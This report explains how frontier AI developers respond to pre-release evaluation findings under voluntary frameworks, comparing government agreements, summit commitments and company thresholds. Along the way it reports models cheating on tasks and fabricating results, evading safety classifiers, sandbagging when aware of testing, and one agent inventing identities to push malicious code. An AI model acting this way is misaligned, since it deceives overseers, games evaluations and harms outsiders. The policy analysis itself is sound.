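# What frontier AI developers should do about evaluation findings before release under voluntary frameworks

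## How pre-release evaluation works and who takes part

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time, such as the newest members of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini families. Before release, the developer tests the model for ways it could cause serious harm, such as helping someone attack a computer network or make a chemical weapon. Governments and independent organisations now test many of these models too. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, give one reason: even a well-intentioned developer can have blind spots about its own product when working quickly and under commercial pressure.

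European Union law requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them. In the United States and the United Kingdom, government testing before release relies on voluntary frameworks, which are commitments or procedures that a developer can decline without breaking a law. A finding is a result that an evaluator reports to the developer as relevant to the risk of releasing the model.

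### One evaluation from start to finish

An outside evaluation usually has six steps. The developer grants access, the evaluator runs its tests and reports to the developer, the developer responds and decides whether to release the model, and monitoring continues after release. The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI launched in the summer of 2026, is a useful example because the evaluator described the terms of the evaluation in some detail.

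METR (2026), an independent organisation that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, evaluated OpenAI's Sol. OpenAI gave it the final version of the model and a "railfree" version without guardrails. METR could also read the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI provided a setup guide for Codex, its coding tool, and answers to a risk questionnaire.

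METR then gave the model a set of software tasks to estimate its "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, so the estimate depended on how METR treated cheating. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement.

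Even so, the independent evaluator did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research, or that the model met the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this conclusion partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other test scores that OpenAI itself had shared.

METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. Both sides understood this as a check for confidential material, and METR states that the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

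OpenAI's visible response was to acknowledge "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its system card, the document that a developer publishes to describe a model's tests and risks, as R&D World reported. Many of the card's observations of misbehaviour came from OpenAI's own simulations of deployment, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. In other cases, the developer corrects a document. When METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, it expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines METR anticipated in its updated review. A developer may also repair a safeguard, retrain the model or narrow the group of people who can use it.

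The decision to release GPT-5.6 was OpenAI's. The company ran a preview before general availability and describes that period as its most extensive evaluation to date, with automated tests and human "red teaming", in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weak points.

Monitoring catches problems that the tests missed. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Claude Opus 5 inside the company caught the model occasionally trying to get round safety classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous requests) or network restrictions. OpenAI says it is broadly deploying monitoring for misaligned behaviour for its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught Sol misbehaving. It added that a future model with fewer visible faults might worry it more, because the model could have learned to hide them. METR also said that a traditional pre-release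 test cannot determine whether this has happened without deep access to a developer's internal systems.

### Capability, safeguard and propensity

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Anthropic, for example, tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a harmful influence campaign by itself. It found that a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse, fell well below the ability such a campaign needs. The fully trained model declined the tasks, so testing it alone would not have shown what Opus 5 could do if someone got past its refusals.

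Evaluators often ask for a version without safeguards, because safeguards can hide much of what a model can do. For example, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra protections against misuse in areas such as cybersecurity. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 where those protections stay inactive, and about as well as an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, where they trigger. An evaluator with access only to Fable 5 could easily mistake the older model's level for the new model's limit.

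Testing without safeguards can be dangerous. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran cyber tests with internet access and with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The attempt failed, and the institute identified no real-world harm. These conditions also differ from ordinary customer use, so a capability finding shows what a model could do if its safeguards failed but provides little evidence of how likely they are to fail.

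A safeguard evaluation tests how well the protections around a model prevent misuse. Testers may try jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards are meant to refuse, or may simply ask sensitive questions. DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions from the company Scale AI, uses the direct approach, with realistic questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran it on roughly 30 frontier models. Even when a model recognised a question as potentially dangerous, it still answered in most scenarios, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The questions also relate to capability, because Scale wanted to know how much "uplift", or help beyond existing knowledge, a novice could get from the answers. The models were right about half the time, and the best about two thirds of the time.

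A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do without being asked. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in simulations of a research assistant's job inside an AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. Three were Claude models, including a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, and the fourth was GPT-5. The AI Security Institute later expanded the tests and ran them on pre-release snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7.

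Results of this kind are the hardest to interpret, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. Removing the safeguards does not solve this problem. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, specialises in "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers did not intend. Its *Scheming research* lists an evaluation in which a snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 strategically underperformed and showed strong signs of knowing it was being evaluated. Meta's Muse Spark, which Apollo assessed in 2026, had the highest rate of such awareness that Apollo had seen.

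### What each party can see and do

How much an evaluator can learn depends on its access. Hurel and colleagues, whose work Google supported, describe three levels. With black-box access, the evaluator sends questions and sees answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as its raw chain of thought, and sometimes the ability to retrain it on new data. White-box access covers everything, including the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) and its development records. On this scale, METR had grey-box access to Sol. Evaluators and developers have not agreed on a minimum level. Developers have a reason to be cautious, because each step towards white-box access exposes more of their most valuable property to theft.

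The developer itself sees all of this. It also chooses which outsiders to admit and on what terms, and it decides whether to release.

In the US government, the main evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier partnerships. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The centre's remit, as described in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation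 and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, covers voluntary agreements, evaluations, voluntary standards and coordination with other agencies, but includes no power to stop or delay a release.

UK AISI is in a similar position. It assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, by Hurel and colleagues' count. A minister told Parliament in July 2026 that the institute receives early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, Anthropic and OpenAI have also shared non-public tools and details of their protections for its work on safeguards. Access varies by developer. In the sabotage study, Souly and colleagues could read the full chain of thought of the Claude models but not that of GPT-5. The institute does not certify anything. When its testing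 programme was new, the trade association techUK (2024) explained that the government did not intend the evaluations to label models "safe" or "unsafe".

Private evaluators have no public authority and depend on developers for access. Of the 15 model evaluation reports in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, 12 came out of partnerships with developers. METR produced the other three, on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, without company involvement. METR accepts no payment for this work, but it accepts access and free use of the models. It obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies showed it their most capable internal models and had no right to approve the final report. They could, however, redact non-public information or withdraw without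 any announcement. METR concedes that its need for good relations with the companies affected how hard it pushed back on redactions.

A private evaluator can always withhold its opinion. Apollo Research declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic released the model in February 2026 without one.

After launch, outside companies such as business customers, cloud providers and security firms can also test the model. Most have only black-box access, but they can test the product the public uses, including its safeguards, for as long as they like. A company that finds a flaw can report it to the developer or a government, or make it public, but it cannot require the developer to fix it.

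### Three voluntary choices

Under a voluntary framework, a developer decides separately whether to submit a model for testing, whether to act on the result, and whether to publish the result or the action it took.

Developers' choice over whether to submit models for testing became a public issue in September 2026, when the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release (summarised in Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called this a "worrying precedent", and the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued that an institute that relies on developers volunteering "has no teeth". The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, which quotes both, adds that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra only days before,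 so one refusal need not mean that the system is failing. The British government had declined earlier in the summer to rule out making such testing a legal requirement, according to eWeek.

As the US and UK governments describe their work with developers, a company that allows testing still decides what to fix and whether to delay the model's release until the fix is made. NIST writes that CAISI's agreements drive "voluntary product improvements", and the UK government describes UK AISI's work as helping companies to make "risk-aware deployment decisions". Both institutes work with Anthropic and OpenAI to find and fix vulnerabilities.

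A developer could submit a model for evaluation and repair a serious flaw without telling anyone outside the process, or publish an alarming result and change nothing. Government evaluators also withhold material that is commercially sensitive or touches on national security.

An agreement to be tested sets who receives the model and roughly when, but does not by itself set what must follow a bad result. When NIST announced the May agreements, it named no finding that would oblige a developer to delay a release, strengthen a safeguard or warn anyone. The White House said on 3 August 2026 that it had finalised its own voluntary testing framework, but it disclosed neither the text nor the testing metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not released the framework in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework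 for testing AI models remains hidden*), so the public could not check whether developers that join must act on what the testers find.

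## What current voluntary frameworks ask developers to do after a finding

A developer that receives a worrying finding can reply to the evaluator, reduce the risk, test the model again, delay the release or decide not to release the model. Most voluntary frameworks now in use require few of these steps. The main exceptions are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Developers that sign either one promise to hold back a model if its risks are too high, although they make that judgement themselves.

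The table shows what each framework requires of a developer after a finding.

| Framework | Reply to the evaluator | Mitigation | Retest | Delay | Refusal to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | No | Yes, if risk reaches the developer's threshold | Developer must judge the remaining risk, but need not repeat the test | Yes, until the remaining risk is below the threshold | Yes, if mitigation cannot bring the risk below the threshold |
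| CAISI agreements, August 2024 and May 2026 | None announced | Voluntary | None announced | None announced | None announced |
| EU code, Safety and Security chapter, July 2025 | No, but the developer must explain its decision to the EU's AI Office | Yes, if the risk is unacceptable | Yes, a new round of risk assessment | Yes, until the risk is acceptable | Yes, where necessary |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Left to the August framework | Left to the August framework | Left to the August framework | Up to 30 days of government access, whatever the result | No |
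| US testing framework, August 2026 | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | No | Companies should fix "issues" | No, but an outsider should assess the company's controls | No | No |

### The first commitments, in Washington and Seoul

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the Biden administration that their AI systems would undergo security testing "carried out in part by independent experts", as Fortune reported in *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI agree to follow AI safety rules* (2023). The tests were to cover major risks in areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity. The companies also promised to set up ways for people to report vulnerabilities in their systems.

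These promises covered testing before release and some public reporting, but not what a company should do in between. If testers had found that a new model gave useful help with making a biological weapon, the company would have kept its promise by running the test. The promises set no level of danger at which it had to change the model or postpone the launch.

The closest thing to a release rule in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* concerns model weights. The companies agreed that they should release weights only when they intended to and had considered the security risks, which still allows a company to consider a risk and release the weights anyway.

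The administration extended the commitments to more companies that September. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies intended to follow them until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

The Seoul commitments went much further. Sixteen companies, including xAI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, had signed when the British and South Korean governments announced the commitments. Each company promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced them, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

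Under the Seoul text, a company must check whether its model has reached a threshold and must set out in advance what it will do if it has. It may continue developing or deploying the model only if it judges that the risk remaining after mitigation would stay below the threshold. If no mitigation can bring the risk under the threshold, signatories promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

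This wording covers mitigation, delay and refusal. It also applies to development, which matters for risks that arise inside the company. For example, if a model might sabotage its developer's research, cancelling the public launch would not remove that risk.

Under the Seoul commitments, the developer makes every judgement. It sets the thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and decides whether the model has reached them. It should also consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". If UK AISI told a developer that its testers had got past a model's safeguards within hours, the commitments would not require the developer to respond. It would have to act only if it concluded that the flaw pushed the risk over its own threshold. A developer with a very high threshold could therefore release the model without breaking its commitments, even if it disagreed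 completely with the evaluator.

Signatories also make only a loose commitment to retest. They promise to have processes for checking whether their mitigations are adequate, but not to repeat the test that revealed the problem or to let the original evaluator test again.

### The European code

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU code follows much the same logic as the Seoul text but sets out the procedure in more detail. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign can use the chapter to show that they meet their legal duties under the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. Developers that do not sign have the same duties and must show compliance in another way. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only this chapter.

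A signatory begins by identifying the systemic risks its model could create. These always include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. The signatory then analyses each risk, partly by testing the model, and compares the results with acceptance criteria it wrote beforehand. Those criteria must include measurable risk tiers based on what the model can do. The signatory must also leave a safety margin, because its tests may have missed something and its mitigations may work less well than expected.

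The signatory may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it does not, or if it can foresee that they will soon become unacceptable, then before continuing it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary and put safety or security mitigations in place. It must then repeat the whole assessment, from identifying the risks to deciding whether they are acceptable.

This last step, reassessment, fills a gap in the Seoul text. Under the code, a developer that blocks a jailbreak must reassess the risk with the new safeguard in place rather than assume that the block works. The reassessment may also catch new problems that a repair creates, such as a safety filter that stops one kind of request but lets through a reworded version.

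The chapter requires the signatory to send a "Model Report" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, but does not require it to answer an outside evaluator directly. In the report, the signatory must justify its view that the risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also explain how it decided to proceed, including whether and how input from independent evaluators affected the decision. A developer that ignored a serious finding would find it hard to write this explanation honestly.

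The duties are stricter than those in any of the American texts, but they still leave the developer considerable freedom. The signatory writes its own acceptance criteria. It can also go without outside evaluators if it has shown that the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The AI Act governs the European market, so a developer could release a model elsewhere while holding it back from Europe to repair a flaw.

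### Federal testing in the United States

US government testing agreements focus on access to models. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release and provided for joint research on how to evaluate and reduce risks. The institute also planned to send both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. As NIST announced them, neither these agreements nor those of May 2026 require a company to respond to the government's feedback, act on it or wait for it before releasing a model.

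The feedback can still be useful, because a developer that learns of a flaw from government specialists before launch can fix it while few people have the model, and has commercial reasons to do so. It is harder to resolve cases where the developer disputes the finding or where a proper fix would take longer than its launch schedule allows, and the announcements give no procedure for either.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", added a set period of government access. The order is mainly about cyber risk. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026) explains that advanced models can find unknown vulnerabilities on their own, write working exploits and carry out complex cyber operations with very little human help.

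The first step is a classified benchmark that tests a model's cyber capabilities. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop it, according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). The same three bodies set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA administers the tests, according to another law firm's summary, Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

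Because the benchmark measures cyber capabilities, other dangers would not by themselves make a model "covered". A model with modest cyber capabilities could give expert help with a chemical weapon, or try to sabotage safety research, and still fall outside this part of the order. CAISI could test for those dangers under its own agreements, but the order's 30-day period would not apply.

According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a participating developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", who get it before everyone else so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Some news reports simplified this sequence, such as the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*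 (2026), which described access up to 30 days before a model's broader release. The arrangement gives people who defend computer networks a head start over attackers, which is useful even if the developer changes nothing about the model.

The length of the access period was controversial. A draft in May would have allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed to cut this to 14, BGR reports. The White House rejected the draft. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) writes that the final order was reportedly edited in response to industry concerns. Ninety days would have given testers more time to find a flaw, and the developer more time to fix it and have the fix checked. It could also have delayed a launch by three months while competitors release new models every few months, and network defenders would have had to wait longer too.

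Neither length would have settled what happens after a bad result. If government testers discover on day 20 that a covered model can break into a widely used banking system, they can warn the developer, which may well decide to delay the release. They cannot require a delay, because Section 3(c) of the order rules out any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. This disclaimer covers both the development and the distribution of AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026).

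The order could still affect launch dates. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. The firm also thinks the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

### The unpublished August framework

The order left the details of cooperation between developers and the government to a framework that agencies had to design by 1 August 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The White House declared that framework finished on 3 August without publishing it.

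Most public information about the process comes from people familiar with it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that officials told companies to submit models that were as close to launch-ready as possible. A mix of administration officials, rather than a single agency, would run the review.

Testing a nearly finished model makes sense because developers keep training it and adjusting its safeguards until shortly before release, so results from an early version may no longer apply to the released model. But a late test leaves little time to respond. A developer can often add a filter or restrict an account type in a few days. Removing a dangerous capability may require retraining, and by then the company may have announced a launch date and promised the model to customers. Testing early and then checking the final version would avoid much of this problem,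 but would take more of everyone's time.

Because agencies share the review, a developer needs to know which official speaks for the government when two agencies disagree about a finding, and who will judge whether the developer's fix is good enough. The framework may cover both points, but if so, those provisions are not public.

The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Fortune reports that some observers expect this to help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, because they will face fewer obstacles. It also leaves out the models that most worry Washington, which come from Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, though a voluntary framework would have covered those developers only if they agreed to take part. The omission matters for American developers too. A company that finds a flaw in a model on its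 own servers can restrict access or switch the model off, but it cannot take back published weights. With an open-weight model, its last chance to act on a finding is therefore before release.

The administration has refused to release the framework's records. There is a reasonable case for keeping parts of the framework secret, because a published cyber benchmark could show attackers which abilities to look for, and developers could train their models to do well, or deliberately badly, on the exact questions. The case for secrecy is much weaker for the duties that follow a test. The government could say whether a developer must reply to a finding, fix a flaw or postpone a launch without revealing any test question.

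### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The text of the newest American framework is public. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It is about a page long. It describes four "layers of controls and audits" that each company should put in place, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

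1. The company should have "robust internal controls" that track what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and during deployment. These should cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in ways that nobody intended.
2. An internal team should ensure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and "that any issues are remediated".
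3. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors should oversee the work, receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensure that the company remedies any issues they identify.

None of these duties governs the decision to release a model. The company should fix the issues that it or its auditors find, but the text does not require it to do so before launch or to retest the model after a repair. It also sets no level of risk at which the company must hold a model back. The fourth duty comes closest, because a board committee that took it seriously might refuse to approve a launch while a dangerous flaw remained. But National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the text does not specify what the committee must do when an auditor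 identifies a serious problem. The first duty refers to monitoring during deployment, so the signatories clearly expected to find and fix some problems after release.

The external auditor assesses whether a company's controls work as intended, not whether a model is safe enough to release. If a company's monitoring correctly detected that its new model could design a dangerous pathogen, the auditor could truthfully report that the monitoring works, but the company would still have to decide what to do about the model. The Joint Commitment gives little guidance on that decision beyond a general instruction to remedy "issues", and the company decides what counts as an issue. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, made a related criticism that the accord lets companies "define what counts as safety" (quoted in MercoPress, *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary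 artificial intelligence safety accord*, 2026).

A former staff member of CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, criticizes the accord because its signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. The critic argues in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that a government lawyer would immediately strike out both words, because nobody could ever show that a company had broken such a promise. The accord uses "will" only where the companies agree to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

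This criticism is fair, but it leaves out the signatories' statement near the end of the text that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. So the companies did commit to the four layers. The bigger weakness is that a company could adopt all four and still release a model with a serious unresolved risk.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that the accord was "a start" and would not be the last thing the companies did (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers it in many ways a positive step but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, 2026). The accord changed the administration's position on outside evaluators. *Trump backs independent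 AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that officials had been sceptical of the groups best suited to this work because of the groups' perceived ideological leanings.

The Joint Commitment does not cover every important American developer. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Both companies had signed the Seoul commitments two years earlier, which on paper make a stronger promise than the Joint Commitment about when to hold back a model. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI signed both. The Joint Commitment neither cancels nor repeats the Seoul promise. Its signatories could add a rule on releases at the regular meetings they have agreed to hold, and they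 acknowledged in the text that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

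## Which findings should require a response

The Joint Commitment calls for companies to fix "issues" but does not define the term. Developers need a more exact rule because a large evaluation produces many unwelcome results, most of which do not justify changing a launch. A trigger is the evidence, agreed in advance, that requires a developer to act.

A threshold is a capability, such as breaking into well-protected computer systems without human help, and a trigger is the evidence of it that requires a response. Testers cannot observe the capability directly. They can see the model break into some systems, with certain tools and a certain budget, so someone has to decide how much of this evidence is enough. A developer that waits for proof may release the model before the proof arrives, but one that acts on every hint will spend much of its time on false alarms.

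Two triggers for a response work better than one: weak evidence of a grave danger should require a temporary step, such as limiting who inside the company can use the model while testers investigate, and strong evidence should require full protections. OpenAI did roughly this with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it was pausing internal work on Astra until that work met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. At the time, OpenAI had only what its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* calls "preliminary evidence" that Astra might have reached the highest cyber capability level in its safety framework. By the launch on 3 September, it had concluded that Astra had reached that level.

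### What each kind of finding calls for

When a model's capability passes a threshold, the developer should add protections that match the danger before outsiders can use the model. Removing the capability is often impractical because a model that is good at finding software flaws is also good at helping people repair them.

UK AISI published a clear example of a capability finding in December 2026. The institute built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. OpenAI had already placed both Astra models at its highest cyber level, so the result supported that rating. A developer that had given such a model a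 lower rating should reconsider it after a result like this.

When a safeguard fails, the developer should repair it and look for the same weakness elsewhere. The urgency depends on what the safeguard protects. If a model can provide no more chemistry information than a textbook, a jailbreak exposes little. Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, OpenAI found that their resistance to jailbreaks had worsened, and it adjusted which high-risk requests the models would refuse. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credits OpenAI for reporting this plainly but thinks the change only partly solved the problem.

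An unwanted tendency can cause harm even if nobody tries to misuse the model, so better filters on users' requests may not help. The developer should find out what triggers the behaviour, limit what the model can reach and monitor what it does. Finding the cause can take months. Mythos 5 attempted a real attack during the July tests, and the AI Security Institute did not publish its investigation of why until late October.

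Some tests are too weak to support a conclusion. The developer then needs a better test, because changing the model won't fix the measurement. For example, a test may limit the model's computing power too tightly. The AI Security Institute found that raising this limit changes an agent's measured capability, so a poor score under a tight limit is weak evidence that a model is safe. Setup errors can also produce wrong scores. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark almost three weeks after the model's launch because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

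Several of these findings can apply to the same model, and the combination may be worse than any of them alone. For example, a tendency to attack other people's systems is an emergency in a highly capable model, while a weak model's attacks would mostly fail.

### Judging how serious a finding is

Developers should first consider how severe the harm could be. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which contains the company's thresholds, covers "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Developers should also consider whether anyone could undo the harm, since nobody can recall a released pathogen the way a company can restore a deleted database from a backup.

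The next test is how much help the model adds to what people can already get from textbooks, search engines and older models. A developer that compares each model only with the one before it can miss a large total increase made up of small steps. OpenAI's framework avoids this for biological and chemical weapons by comparing each model with the tools available in 2021.

Ease of exploitation covers the skill, time and money a person would need to turn the finding into harm. Help Net Security reports that in the Zero Energy tests, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, while GPT-6 Astra's cost $429 and took 42.6 hours. Many criminals could afford that. But UK AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, which a criminal would first have to get past. A developer therefore needs to know both how hard the attack is and how hard it is to get the model to attempt it.

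Breadth is the range of requests, users and targets that a finding affects. A jailbreak that works for one oddly worded question matters less than one that works for almost any dangerous question. Experts can still disagree sharply about how serious a single jailbreak is, as they did over Claude Fable 5.

The last test is confidence in the result. A developer should ask whether the testers could repeat it, how closely the conditions resembled real use, and what else could explain it. UK AISI listed many reasons for caution about Zero Energy. For example, the network had no security team responding to the attack, some standard Windows protections were off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but cautioned that it did not prove that AI can reliably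 break into any hardened organisation.

Combining these five tests into a single score would hide the most important distinction, which is between severity and confidence. Severity should determine how quickly the developer acts, and confidence should determine whether the first step is temporary or lasting. An uncertain sign that a model can help design a pandemic pathogen deserves a response the same day, even if the response is only to restrict access and run a better test. A well-proven but minor flaw, such as a tendency to give wrong film recommendations, can wait for the next update.

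### How three developers write their thresholds

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a document that turns some of these tests into rules. The table compares version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) and version 3 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025).

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
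|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | High: real help for a novice in making a known threat. Critical: help for an expert in developing a highly dangerous new one, or production without human help | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making known weapons. A higher threshold covers help for expert teams with new and far more destructive ones | Enough help for actors with low or medium resources to add expected harm on a severe scale |
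| Cyberattacks | High: removes obstacles to attacking on a large scale. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help | No formal threshold | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| AI research | High: like giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled mid-career assistant. Critical: fully automated AI research | Automates or dramatically speeds up the work of top research teams in sensitive fields | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or automates the work of a research team |
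| Unwanted tendencies | No separate threshold | Covers models that people rely on heavily and that have enough access and ability to commit serious sabotage | Experimental levels for models that could undermine human control |

OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model at either of its two levels, High and Critical. A model at Critical also needs them during development, because it could do severe harm from inside the company. This is why preliminary evidence about Astra affected internal work long before any customer could use the model.

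The line between the two cyber levels is fairly concrete. OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 below Critical because the models could find flaws and produce parts of an attack, but could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened target on their own. Astra could combine such parts into a complete attack. OpenAI reports that it broke out of a browser's protective sandbox and, separately, gained full control of a hardened operating system. These results help assess ease of exploitation as well as severity, because they show how little human skill an attack would still need.

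Google DeepMind's thresholds depend on expected harm, which combines how likely harm is with how bad it would be. This comes closer to what society cares about, but testing alone cannot show whether a model has reached such a threshold. Analysts must also estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed, and careful analysts could easily disagree about those estimates even if they accept all the same test results.

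Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds" below its main thresholds to trigger an early response. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks without reaching the main one. The company responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on mitigations. A developer with only the main threshold might have done nothing until a later model crossed it.

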